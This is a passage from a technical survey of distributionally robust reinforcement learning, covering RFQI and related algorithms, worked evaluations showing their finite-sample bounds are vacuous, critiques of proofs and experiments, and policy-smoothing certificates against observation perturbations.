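$V_{\min}$ is still a problem, because nobody can search a huge state space for its worst state. Panaganti and colleagues therefore assume a fail-state, which pays nothing and which the system never leaves under any model in the set. Their example is a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. With rewards of at least zero, $V_{\min}$ is then zero, and the worst case becomes

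$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[V]=\max_{\eta\ge 0}\left\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb{E}_{P^o}\big[(\eta-V)_+\big]\right\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise.

The two-action example confirms the formula. For the risky action at $\rho=0.1$, the expression in braces is $0.9\eta-0.1\eta=0.8\eta$ up to $\eta=100$ and then falls, so the maximum is 80. For the safe action, it is $0.9\eta$ up to $\eta=85$ and then falls, so the maximum is 76.5. These are the values for the set in which the adversary can reach the worthless state from anywhere. Making the fail-state assumption therefore means accepting that set, under which the risky action was the robust choice.

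### Learning η for every state at once

Each state and action has its own best $\eta$, and solving for them one at a time is infeasible in a large problem. RFQI trains a second function $g(s,a)$ to supply them all, by minimising the average over the data of

$$\big(g(s_i,a_i)-\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a')\big)_+-(1-\rho)\,g(s_i,a_i)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $g$ at a given state-action pair is the probability that the next value lies below $g$, minus $1-\rho$. The slope is zero when $g$ equals the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the next value, so minimising the loss is a form of quantile regression. If $g$ can be chosen independently at each pair, minimising the average loss also minimises the loss at every pair. A neural network cannot choose these values independently, so it minimises the loss at each pair only approximately.

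Each round of the algorithm then has two regressions:

1. With $Q_k$ fixed, fit $g_k$ by minimising the loss above.
2. With $g_k$ fixed, fit $Q_{k+1}$ by least squares to the targets
$$r_i+\gamma\Big[(1-\rho)\,g_k(s_i,a_i)-\big(g_k(s_i,a_i)-\max_{a'}Q_k(s'_i,a')\big)_+\Big]$$

After $K$ rounds, the policy picks the action with the highest $Q_K$.

The worst case is a maximum over $\eta$, so a badly trained $g$ gives targets that are too low on average. Poor optimisation therefore makes the algorithm too cautious, whereas in adversarial training it can make the policy look more robust than it is.

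### Four assumptions and three terms

The guarantee, Theorem 1 of the paper, requires four things:

1. Concentrability with constant $C$, for the visits of every policy under the nominal model.
2. Completeness of the class $\mathcal{F}$ of value functions, up to an error $\varepsilon_c$.
3. A fail-state.
4. Dual realisability, which means that for every function in $\mathcal{F}$, the class $\mathcal{G}$ of candidates for $g$ contains one whose loss is within $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ of the lowest possible.

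Let $J$ be the robust value averaged over starting states. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the learned policy $\pi_K$ then satisfies

$$J^{\pi^*}-J^{\pi_K}\le\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\,\big(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\rho(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The first term is the error from stopping after $K$ rounds. The second is the error from limited function classes, which more data cannot remove. The third is the statistical error from using $N$ records, where $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ are the numbers of functions in the two classes.

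The second assumption needs a small correction. As printed, it concerns the exact robust update, but the proof applies it to the update with any $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$, which requires a stronger condition on $\mathcal{F}$. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) states the assumption in this form.

### The bound in numbers

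Panaganti and colleagues do not evaluate their bound, so the figures below are calculated here from their experimental settings. For Hopper they used $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho=0.5$, a million records, value networks with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, and a network for $g$ with two layers of 64. One value network and one network for $g$ together have about 132,000 weights. At 32 bits per weight, they can represent at most $2^{4.2\text{ million}}$ pairs of functions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 2.9 million. The calculation sets $C$ to 1, its lowest possible value.

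| Factor in the statistical term | Value for Hopper |
|---|---|
| $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Constants, $16\sqrt{18}$ | 68 |
| $1/\rho$ | 2 |
| $\sqrt C$ | 1 |
| $\sqrt{\log(2\lvert\mathcal F\rvert\lvert\mathcal G\rvert/\delta)/N}$ | 1.7 |
| Product | about $2\times10^{8}$ |

The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. The bound is about two million times that maximum, which makes it vacuous. Reducing the statistical term to 100 would take about $5\times10^{18}$ records.

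The term is large mainly because of its three factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, each equal to 100. One arises because a wrong value can make the policy choose badly at every later step, another because errors accumulate over the rounds, and the third because the regression targets can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. The size of the networks matters less. If the logarithm were 10 instead of 2.9 million, which corresponds to about 22,000 combinations of functions, the term would still be about 430,000.

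Setting $C=1$ is also very generous, since it requires the data to match the visits of every policy at once. With $C=10{,}000$, as in the earlier concentrability example, the term would be 100 times larger.

The first of the other two terms is much easier to control than the second, and falls below 1 after about 920 rounds. Keeping the second below 1 would require a root-mean-square completeness error below 0.00004 on a scale of 100, even with a perfect $g$ and $C=1$, and nobody has a way to check that for a neural network.

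Comparing the bound with 100 actually flatters it. With $\rho=0.5$, the adversary can send the robot to the fail-state with probability one half at every step. The robot then earns at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(0.99\times0.5)^t=\frac{1}{1-0.495}\approx1.98$$

Since no policy has a robust value above 1.98, none can fall short of the best by more than that. A sharper proof might use this to replace each factor of 100 with 1.98. The statistical term would then be about 1,800 for these networks, and about 3.3 with a logarithm of 10. Both exceed 1.98, so the term would still be vacuous.

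### The tested algorithm

The program that produced the scores differs from the analysed algorithm in almost every component. Panaganti and colleagues built it on BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning), an offline deep learning method that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data.

| Component | Analysed | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Independent draws from one distribution | Runs of a trained or partly trained policy, some with random actions mixed in |
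| Choice of action | Best of a finite set | Best of a few samples from a generative model of the recorded actions, each adjusted by another network |
| Value function | One exact least-squares fit per round | Twin networks, with slowly updated copies that supply the targets |
| Function $g$ | Exact minimiser over all records | Network trained with Adam, a gradient method, on batches of 1,000 |
| Radius $\rho$ | Given in advance | Best of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 |

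Some of these changes compensate for assumptions that fail in practice. No dataset covers what every policy would do, so the generative model keeps the policy away from actions the data do not cover. This is sensible, but the theorem applies to a policy that can choose any action. The twin networks guard against overestimated values, which the proof controls by assuming coverage and completeness.

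In the theory, the radius $\rho$ is the amount of change the policy must withstand, which depends on the application. In the experiments, Panaganti and colleagues instead tune $\rho$ by search, and they do not describe a separate set of conditions for choosing it.

Errors in the minimisation also seem to matter. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) retested RFQI and reports that it needs 1,000 gradient steps per update to find $g$. With fewer steps, its scores dropped severely, even in the unperturbed environment, which is consistent with a poorly fitted $g$ making the targets too low. The extra steps also made RFQI slow. Training on a version of CartPole took 93 minutes, compared with 7 for ordinary FQI.

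### Results on CartPole, Hopper and HalfCheetah

Panaganti and colleagues also compared FQI and RFQI on CartPole, another pole-balancing task. They recorded 100,000 transitions from a trained policy that took a random action 30% of the time, and trained both algorithms on them. They then varied the push force, the pole length and the chance of a perturbed action. With a 40% chance of perturbation, RFQI's reward was 75% higher than FQI's.

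On the same task, RFQI scored about the same as soft-robust DQN, a 2018 method that optimises for several models together and, unlike RFQI, has no performance guarantee. RFQI had less information, though, because it learned from one fixed dataset from the nominal model, while soft-robust DQN collects fresh data from several models in the uncertainty set.

The gains on the robots were often large:

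| Robot and change | FQI | RFQI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1400 | 3200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | 1400 | 3000 |
| HalfCheetah, joint stiffness changed by more than 50% | 4300 | 5500 |

The damping change barely affected RFQI's score on Hopper, where RFQI also outperformed the soft-robust method. But on the standard benchmark datasets, RFQI only matched FQI when Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness changed, or when HalfCheetah's damping or friction changed. Panaganti and colleagues report these cases as limitations and suspect that the data were not representative of the changes.

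Cui and colleagues had less success with the method. In their tests, both FQI and RFQI performed poorly on HalfCheetah and a pendulum task, even without perturbation. One possible reason they give is that BCQ stays close to the recorded actions, which works badly with their data because a partly random policy generated it.

### What the robust update does in a deterministic simulator

The simulated physics of CartPole, Hopper and HalfCheetah is deterministic once an episode has started, so each state and action has exactly one successor. Every quantile of the next value is then that successor's value $V(s')$, and the exact robust target reduces to

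$$r+\gamma(1-\rho)V(s')$$

This is the target of ordinary FQI with a smaller discount factor, 0.495 instead of 0.99 when $\rho=0.5$. In these simulators the exact robust policy is simply a short-sighted one. With a discount factor of 0.495, a reward two steps ahead counts for about a quarter of its value.

The trained program is not exactly equivalent, because an imperfect $g$ lowers the targets further wherever the next value is hard to predict. But the comparison between RFQI and FQI used a discount factor of 0.99 for both, so it cannot separate the benefit of robustness from that of a shorter horizon. Running FQI with a discount factor of 0.495 would help distinguish them. A policy with a horizon of only about two steps would normally hop poorly, so the generative model, which imitates the actions of a competent policy, may account for much of the unperturbed score.

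Determinism also limits which tests the theorem could cover. If a stiffer joint moves the robot to a slightly different position, the nominal and changed models put all their probability on different states, so their total-variation distance is 1 however close the positions are. Any change of stiffness, damping or gravity that affects the next state therefore lies outside every ball with a radius below 1. With a 40% chance of a perturbed action, however, the next state is the nominal one at least 60% of the time, so the distance is at most 0.4 and the changed model lies inside the ball of radius 0.5. Of the reported gains, the CartPole gain under perturbed actions fits the theory best, and the large gains on the robots come from environments outside the uncertainty set.

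### Rates and a principled loss

Theorists usually defend such a bound on the grounds that it shows how the error scales and that the analysis yields a well-founded loss function. Few would present it as a prediction of the error itself.

Some of the scaling is informative. The statistical error halves when the data quadruple, and it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions rather than on the number of states, which is a real improvement over the tabular counts. Panaganti and colleagues also find that, compared with ordinary FQI under similar assumptions, robustness adds only a factor of $1/\rho^2$ and the logarithm of the size of $\mathcal{G}$ to the number of samples.

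But an upper bound can also scale wrongly. The factor $1/\rho$ grows without limit as the uncertainty set shrinks, even though the problem then approaches the ordinary, non-robust one. It arises because the proof lets $\eta$ range up to $2/(\rho(1-\gamma))$, whereas the quantile that $\eta$ stands for never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the tabular theory, learning with a total-variation set never takes more samples than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms. The 2024 paper by Panaganti and colleagues applies its total-variation bound, which has the same form, to the tabular case, where it exceeds the known lower bound by factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the square root of the number of state-action pairs. These results don't establish whether a million records are enough for Hopper.

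The second half of the defence is stronger. The tested program differs from its non-robust counterpart in two steps, the fitting of $g$ and the new target, and both come directly from the theory. The higher scores on Hopper are therefore evidence that the loss is useful. However, the loss follows from the dual form, which holds without completeness or concentrability, so it would be just as well founded without a proof of the finite-sample bound. In a deterministic simulator, the loss also amounts to something much simpler than a search over models.

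### Other divergences and weaker demands on the data

Total variation is convenient because its dual form averages over next states in a linear way, so a single recorded successor gives an unbiased estimate. For a KL ball of radius $\delta$, the worst-case value is instead

$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\left\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P^o}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\right\}$$

The robust value under the KL set depends on the logarithm of an average over successor states, which can't be estimated by averaging logarithms from records with one successor each. Cui and colleagues therefore train a generative model of the dynamics to supply several successors per record. Their algorithm, DR-SAC, combines the KL set with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy network with an entropy bonus. DR-SAC also learns one function that gives $\beta$ for all states. Fitting that function took only 5 gradient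 steps per update, and DR-SAC trained up to 23 times faster than RFQI. On a lunar-landing task with engine power reduced by 30%, DR-SAC earned 9.8 times the reward of SAC.

The DR-SAC paper proves that an exact version of its algorithm converges to the best robust policy if there are finitely many actions, but its experiments use continuous actions. The uncertainty set is a KL ball around a model, which contains only that model when the model is deterministic, so on a task such as HalfCheetah the exact robust problem is the same as the non-robust one. Any robustness DR-SAC gains there must come from the approximations, most likely because the generative model produces a spread of next states where the simulator has only one.

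The 2024 paper by Panaganti and colleagues covers many divergences with one analysis by replacing the hard limit on the adversary with a penalty. The adversary may choose any model that adds no next states that are impossible under the nominal model, but it incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the divergence between the two models, so a high $\lambda$ means little robustness. The algorithm keeps RFQI's two regressions. For most divergences it needs broader data than RFQI, because the data must also cover the states and actions that policies would visit under the changed models. With KL, the bound contains the factor $e^{1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$. For $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is about 22,000 at $\lambda=10$ and drops to 2.7 only when $\lambda$ reaches 100.

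The second algorithm, HyTQ, is a hybrid whose offline data need to cover only the best robust policy, rather than every policy. It supplements the offline dataset with fresh transitions from the nominal environment, collected with each new policy. The proof splits the loss into two parts. The first comes from undervaluing the best robust policy's actions, which the offline data correct if they cover the states and actions that policy visits. The second comes from overvaluing the learned policy's actions. Running the learned policy corrects this error because it leads to the states and actions whose values are too high and collects data on them.

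In exchange, HyTQ needs a further structural assumption, which limits the number of distinct ways its value estimates can be wrong to a dimension $d$. It still requires completeness and a fail-state, and it works only for total variation. For tasks of $H$ steps, the average loss over the learned policies is of the order

$$\max\{C(\pi^*),1\}\,\frac{\sqrt{dH^3}\,(\lambda+H)\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{\sqrt N}$$

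where $C(\pi^*)$ measures how well the offline data cover the best robust policy. The bound grows with the logarithm itself and not with its square root. With the Hopper networks, a million records, $H=100$, $\lambda=2$ and both $d$ and $C(\pi^*)$ at 1, it comes to about $3\times10^{8}$ before hidden constants, on a scale of 100. Weaker demands on the data did not make the bound any more informative, and the paper reports no experiments.

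Restricting the dynamics is another way to relax the assumptions. If the transition probabilities are linear in known features and the uncertainty set respects that structure, the robust update of any function is linear in the same features, so completeness holds by construction. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms for this setting whose error falls at the best possible rate. They conclude that function approximation is probably harder in robust offline learning than in ordinary offline learning. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) also studies how much data linear representations need. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) extends the divergence penalty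 to the linear setting, with an algorithm that is computationally tractable for general divergences. Linear features suit few robots unless the features are learned first, in which case error in the features replaces the completeness error.

Ghosh and colleagues also use general function classes and a fitted dual function, but they have no offline dataset, so their learner must explore to find informative transitions.

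## Learning robustly by interaction with general function classes

A learner that gathers its own data can only observe states that the nominal environment reaches. This is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a state that never occurs cannot affect the return, but it can make robust reinforcement learning fail, because the worst model in the uncertainty set may often reach states the learner has never seen.

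### A state that training never reaches

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves this with two small environments. Both have a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives no reward. Each episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. Under the nominal model, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one action returns to the good state with a high probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. The two environments differ only in which action is better.

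The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius $\rho$, which may add new successor states. The worst model moves from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$ at each step, so the choice of action in the bad state affects the robust value. But the learner never sees the bad state, so its data look the same in both environments. With $p=0.9$ and $q=\rho=0.1$, the right action gives a robust value of 2.79 and the wrong one 2.71. However the learner chooses, it will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the environments, and there it loses an average of at least 0.04 in robust value per episode.

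Theorists measure such losses by the regret over $K$ training episodes,

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\right]$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy used in episode $k$ and both values are robust values. The learner actually runs in the nominal environment, so this is the loss it would have suffered under the worst model. If the regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss tends to zero. In the example it is at least $0.04K$, so a million episodes are no better than one. A longer version of the construction gives a lower bound proportional to $\rho HK$ for episodes of $H$ steps. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a bound of the same form for games with two players.

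A learner with a simulator that can start in any state could solve this problem by trying each action in the bad state a few times. The difficulty comes from how the learner gets its data, and making the nominal environment slightly more varied does not remove it. Lu and colleagues point out that the nominal model could reach the bad state with probability $2^{-H}$. For $H=100$, the learner would then need about $10^{30}$ episodes to see it once. They also report that a 2022 paper claimed slowly growing regret for environments where every transition can lead to any state, but that its proof misuses a lemma.

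### Assumptions that remove the problem

One solution is to exclude every model that adds successor states, as KL and chi-squared balls do automatically. A real shift violates the assumption that no successor states are added when it produces an outcome that never occurred in training, such as when a robot trained on dry floors slips on ice.

For total variation, Lu and colleagues assume instead that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. A fail-state is the simplest way to satisfy this. The adversary then does the most damage by diverting probability to a worthless state, where the choice of action no longer matters. For any value function $V$ whose minimum is zero, they prove that

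$$\min_{P:\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P^o)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=(1-\rho)\min_{P:\,P\le P^o/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_P[V]$$

where $P^o$ is the nominal model. The models on the right have no new successors, and they make no successor more than $1/(1-\rho)$ times as likely as it is in training. The learner can therefore observe everything it needs.

Adding a fail-state to the example shows what the assumption does. The worst model now sends the learner to the fail-state instead of the bad state, and the best robust value drops from 2.79 to 2.71. Both actions in the bad state achieve that value, so either is optimal. The learner still has not learned how to act in the bad state, but this no longer adds to its regret. If a real shift of the permitted size does lead to the bad state, the policy still earns at least the guaranteed 2.71, but it may miss the additional 0.08 that a better-informed policy would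 earn.

Zheng and Lin defend the assumption with cases where any step may be the last, such as soldiers at war or patients in hospital. The assumption is less suitable for systems that can recover. In the stock-control application of Lu and colleagues, the model includes an emergency state that the system never leaves. A real warehouse would usually work off a backlog of orders, but a policy trained on a model with a permanent emergency cannot learn how to do this.

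With a table and this assumption, learning by interaction is feasible. The algorithm that Lu and colleagues propose adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state and action, and the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. It then follows the policy that looks best, so it keeps trying actions that it knows little about. Up to logarithms and constants, it needs

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

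episodes. For 1,000 state-action pairs, $H=100$, $\rho=0.1$ and an error of 1, that is $10^8$ episodes, or $10^{10}$ steps.

### An optimistic choice among value functions

Ghosh and colleagues replace the table with a general class of functions $\mathcal F$. A candidate $f$ consists of one value function $f_h$ for each step $h$ of the episode. Their algorithm, RFL-$\phi$, starts with all candidates and repeats three operations in every episode:

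1. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one that predicts the highest return from the starting state.
2. Run its greedy policy for one episode in the nominal environment and store the transitions.
3. Discard every candidate that fits the stored transitions badly.

The test in the third operation compares $f_h$ with robust targets computed from $f_{h+1}$. As in RFQI, the algorithm uses a fitted dual function to compute the worst case in these targets. Since the targets are noisy, even the correct value function has a positive squared error. The algorithm therefore subtracts from the error of $f_h$ the smallest error that any function in the class achieves on the same targets, and keeps $f$ only if the difference is at most a threshold $\beta$ at every step. The threshold is large enough that the algorithm keeps the true robust value function with high probability.

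If the true function has not been eliminated, the highest prediction among the remaining functions is at least as high as the best robust value. A policy that achieves this predicted value must therefore be optimal. If the policy achieves less, the function that made the prediction must violate the robust Bellman equation somewhere, and ideally the new data will reveal the error. How quickly the algorithm learns then depends on how often the class can produce a new error that the old data did not rule out.

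The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension $d$ measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of policies in which each policy reveals an error that the earlier ones did not. A policy does this if some candidate has a sizeable average Bellman error on the states and actions the policy visits in the nominal environment, but small errors on those visited by all earlier policies. The dimension is at most on the order of the number of state-action pairs for a table, and roughly the number of features for linear functions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it is small whenever either of two older measures is small, but do not calculate it for neural networks.

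Their theorem bounds the regret by

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le\tilde O\left(\sqrt{d\,H^2B^2K}+\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}\right)$$

where $B$ limits the size of the dual loss, $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ is the error from a limited class of dual functions, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The theorem needs completeness but not concentrability, because the learner collects data on its own policies. For total variation it also needs a fail-state.

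### The sample bound for total variation

For a radius $\sigma$, the theorem leads to a total number of steps of the order of

$$\frac{H^5\,\min\{H,1/\sigma\}^2\,d\,\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the class of dual functions and $T$ is the number of steps itself. With a horizon of 100, a radius of 0.1, a dimension of 10, a logarithm of 100 and an error of 10, this comes to $10^{13}$ steps before constants. A robot that acts 50 times per second would need about 6,300 years.

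Even that error is too large to be useful. As with RFQI, the fail-state limits the robust value, here to at most 10 at a radius of 0.1, so every policy is within 10 of the best. Reducing the error to 1 takes $10^{15}$ steps.

Like RFQI's bound, this one does not depend on the number of states, but it is very loose on small problems. For a table with 1,000 state-action pairs and an error of 1, it gives $10^{18}$ steps, against $10^{10}$ for the tabular algorithm. The bound is $10^8$ times larger here, although Ghosh and colleagues describe their rates as near-optimal.

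### Gaps in the proof

The proof first bounds the regret by Bellman errors averaged over the states visited under the worst model. It then replaces these with averages over the states visited under the nominal model, without justifying the change. The problem is hard because these two sets of states differ and the data contain only the second.

The step can probably be repaired for total variation with a fail-state, because the adversary only moves probability from ordinary states to the fail-state and so never makes an ordinary state more likely. But the repaired argument would have to use the absolute size of the errors. The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension controls averages, in which positive and negative errors can cancel, so the theorem may need a stricter dimension.

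For KL sets the replacement can fail badly. If the nominal model reaches a bad state with probability $2^{-100}$, a KL ball of radius 0.1 lets the adversary raise that to about 0.16%. The bad state then matters for the robust value, but the learner will almost never visit it. The stated KL upper bound, proportional to $H^5\sigma^2d$, has no term for rare transitions. It also falls to zero as the radius shrinks, although an ordinary learning problem remains at radius zero. Ghosh and colleagues themselves list a lower bound for tabular problems that grows with $1/p$, where $p$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. For two states, two actions, $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=0.01$, this lower bound is 250,000 times their upper bound, before constants and logarithms, so the two cannot both be right.

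The term for the dual function has a simpler problem. A lemma allows an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$ at every step of every episode, which adds up to $KH\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$, but the proof divides the error by $KH$ before summing, without explanation. Without that division, an imperfect dual function can cause an average loss per episode that does not shrink with more episodes. An error of 0.01 over 100 steps would allow a loss of 1 per episode on a scale of 10. This does not affect the sample bounds above, which assume zero error.

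### Few samples, unlimited computation

Even a fully repaired theorem would be a statistical result that counts steps in the environment but not the computation needed to make the optimistic choice. That choice requires a constrained search over the whole function class in every episode, and checking a single candidate takes a dual fit and a regression at each of the $H$ steps. If the natural logarithm of the number of pairs of value and dual functions is 100, there are roughly $10^{43}$ pairs, too many to check one by one.

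With neural networks, the natural substitute is gradient training, perhaps with a penalty for violating the constraints. No result shows that this finds the most optimistic candidate, or even one that satisfies the constraints. If the search misses the optimum, the learner may stop improving altogether, because the search may return a function that correctly predicts the value of a mediocre policy. The data will never contradict that function, so the learner will keep using the same policy.

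A table avoids this difficulty because each state-action pair has its own bonus, so one backward pass through the episode gives optimistic values everywhere. The general theory replaces these bonuses with a constraint on whole functions. This removes the dependence on the number of states, but the optimistic values are no longer easy to compute.

### The agent tested on CartPole

Ghosh and colleagues run their experiments with a different algorithm, which their regret theorem does not cover. Their CartPole agent keeps no set of surviving candidates and makes no optimistic choice. It explores by taking random actions, with a probability that falls from 1 to 0.05 over the first 200 of 500 episodes. It trains twin value networks and a dual network by gradient steps on stored transitions.

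The agent's return stayed near the maximum of 500 when the pole was between a quarter and twice its normal length, while the best of three non-robust methods scored between about 330 and 480. When random actions replaced 30% of its own, its return was nearly twice that of DQN. These results are averages over three random seeds.

The published update makes it doubtful that robustness explains these scores. Write $v$ for the estimated value of the next state, $g$ for the output of the dual network, and

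$$x=(g-v)_+-(1-\sigma)g$$

In RFQI, $g$ minimises the average of $x$, and the robust target is $r-\gamma x$. The pseudocode for the CartPole agent instead trains $g$ to bring $x$ close to zero, with the target $r+\gamma(v+x)$. If this training succeeds, $x$ vanishes and the target becomes the ordinary, non-robust $r+\gamma v$. A dual network that outputs zero everywhere achieves this. Ghosh and colleagues write that the pseudocode follows their implementation. If it does, the advantage over DQN may come from the twin networks, a standard remedy for overestimated values.

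The paper states that it uses the radius that performs best in the unperturbed environment, but it uses 0.6 for the tests with random actions and 0.5 for the other two kinds of test. The unperturbed environment is the same for all three, so something else must have influenced the choice.

In the tests with random actions, the agent with a radius of 0.6 also collected two to five times as much reward as the tabular algorithm of Lu and colleagues at most noise levels. Ghosh and colleagues present that algorithm as an exact solver for the robust problem. No policy can have a higher robust value than an exact solution, so the gap must come from something other than the quality of the robust planning. A tabular algorithm has to divide CartPole's four continuous state variables into a grid, and a coarse grid is one likely reason for the low scores.

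### Several agents

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to games in which every agent has its own reward and its own uncertainty set. The goal is an equilibrium, where no agent can raise its robust value by changing only its own behaviour. A table for such a game needs an entry for every combination of actions, which means 9.8 million entries per state for ten agents with five actions each.

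The new algorithm, RoMEX-$\phi$, does not discard candidates. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted payoffs when the underlying value functions violate the robust Bellman equation, and then looks for an equilibrium of the penalised payoffs. A robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient $d_{\text{M}}$ takes the place of the Bellman–Eluder dimension. It measures how well small errors on past data limit the errors in predicting the value of new joint policies. The regret bound is of the order of

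$$d_{\text{M}}\sqrt K+Hd_{\text{M}}+HB^2\sqrt{K\log(|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|KHm/\delta)}+\varepsilon_{\text{dual}}$$

for $m$ agents. It has no explicit dependence on the number of states or joint actions, but its constants are large. If $B$ is as large as in the single-agent theorem, the third term alone is about $10^9\sqrt K$ for a horizon of 100, a radius of 0.1 and a logarithm of 100. With robust values of at most 10, the bound says nothing until $K$ exceeds $10^{16}$ episodes.

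The uncertainty set again excludes new successor states. The penalty replaces the hard constraints of the single-agent algorithm, but the method is still computationally demanding because it fits a dual function for each candidate joint policy. With two agents, two actions per agent, and ten states, there are about a million deterministic joint policies for a single decision, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

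In experiments with total-variation shifts, Ghosh and colleagues found RoMEX-$\phi$ much more resilient than its non-robust counterpart and competitive with an exact tabular method. Exact tabular methods can only solve small games, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the approximation is accurate than that it works at scale.

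## Certificates for a trained network by policy smoothing

The finite-sample theorems above do not cover the networks used in the experiments. A certificate instead gives a guarantee for a network that has already been trained. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove one that holds for any policy, however it was trained. It requires neither completeness nor concentrability, and it does not show that the policy is close to optimal.

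### A lower limit from noisy episodes

The adversary adds a perturbation $\epsilon_t$ to the observation at each step $t$, within a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\epsilon_t\rVert^2}\le B$$

The adversary can save this budget for the steps that matter, such as when the ball in Pong is close to the paddle. In the earlier work on perturbed observations, it got a fresh budget at every step.

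The defence, policy smoothing, is to add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number the agent observes, in training and in use. One then runs the noisy agent without an adversary and counts how often it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its success rate against any adversary with budget $B$ is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$.

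Suppose the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 under noise of size 0.2. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)=1.645$, the certified success rate is $\Phi(1.645-0.5)$, or about 0.87, for a budget of 0.1, and $\Phi(1.645-2)$, or about 0.36, for a budget of 0.4. More noise makes the certificate fall more slowly as the budget grows, but it usually lowers the success rate at zero budget. The last column assumes that doubling the noise lowers that rate to 0.85.

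| Budget | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Success can mean any event, including a return above some threshold. Applying the formula to every threshold and adding up the results gives a lower limit on the expected return. For example, suppose a noisy agent's return is always 0, 100 or 200. If it gets at least 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.9, its expected return is 189. With an attack budget equal to the standard deviation of the noise, the guaranteed probabilities fall to 0.91 and 0.61, so the certified expected return is 152.

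### An adversary that watches the agent

The method comes from image classification, where a classifier receives one image plus noise. Without an adversary, the noisy image follows a Gaussian centred on the true image. An adversary can move the centre by at most $B$. Two Gaussians of the same shape whose centres are a known distance apart overlap by a known amount, which limits how much the probability of the right label can change.

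The proof for smoothed classifiers does not extend to an episode treated as one long image made of all its observations, because an adversary in reinforcement learning can react to what the agent does. For example, the noise at the first step might push a CartPole agent towards the wrong action. The adversary sees the action, infers something about the noise, and attacks at the second step only if the action was wrong. The shift at the second step then depends on the noise at the first, so the noisy observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian, as the proof requires.

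Kumar and colleagues repair the proof by replacing the adversary with simpler ones that are at least as harmful in the worst case. They first make the adversary's choices deterministic, because its most harmful option does at least as much damage as the average one.

The proof then works backwards from the last step. The noise still to come is independent of everything that has happened up to the observation at step $j$. With that history fixed, the noise is therefore an ordinary Gaussian, and the adversary can shift its centre by at most the remaining budget. The worst-case harm from a shift depends only on its length, so the adversary can just as well use the whole remainder on the first number in the observation at step $j$. Repeating this argument for earlier steps moves the entire budget to the first number of the first observation.

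The last step is to compare two one-dimensional Gaussians whose means differ by $B$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, the success event whose probability the attack lowers most has the form "the first noisy number lies below a threshold". If the threshold is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ above the true value, this event has probability $p$ without the attack and the certified probability with it.

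The formula is tight. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the agent earns its reward only if the first noisy number is below the threshold, and in that game the adversary achieves the bound. Proving a higher bound for a particular game would require information about that game beyond the success rate.

### What 10,000 episodes can establish

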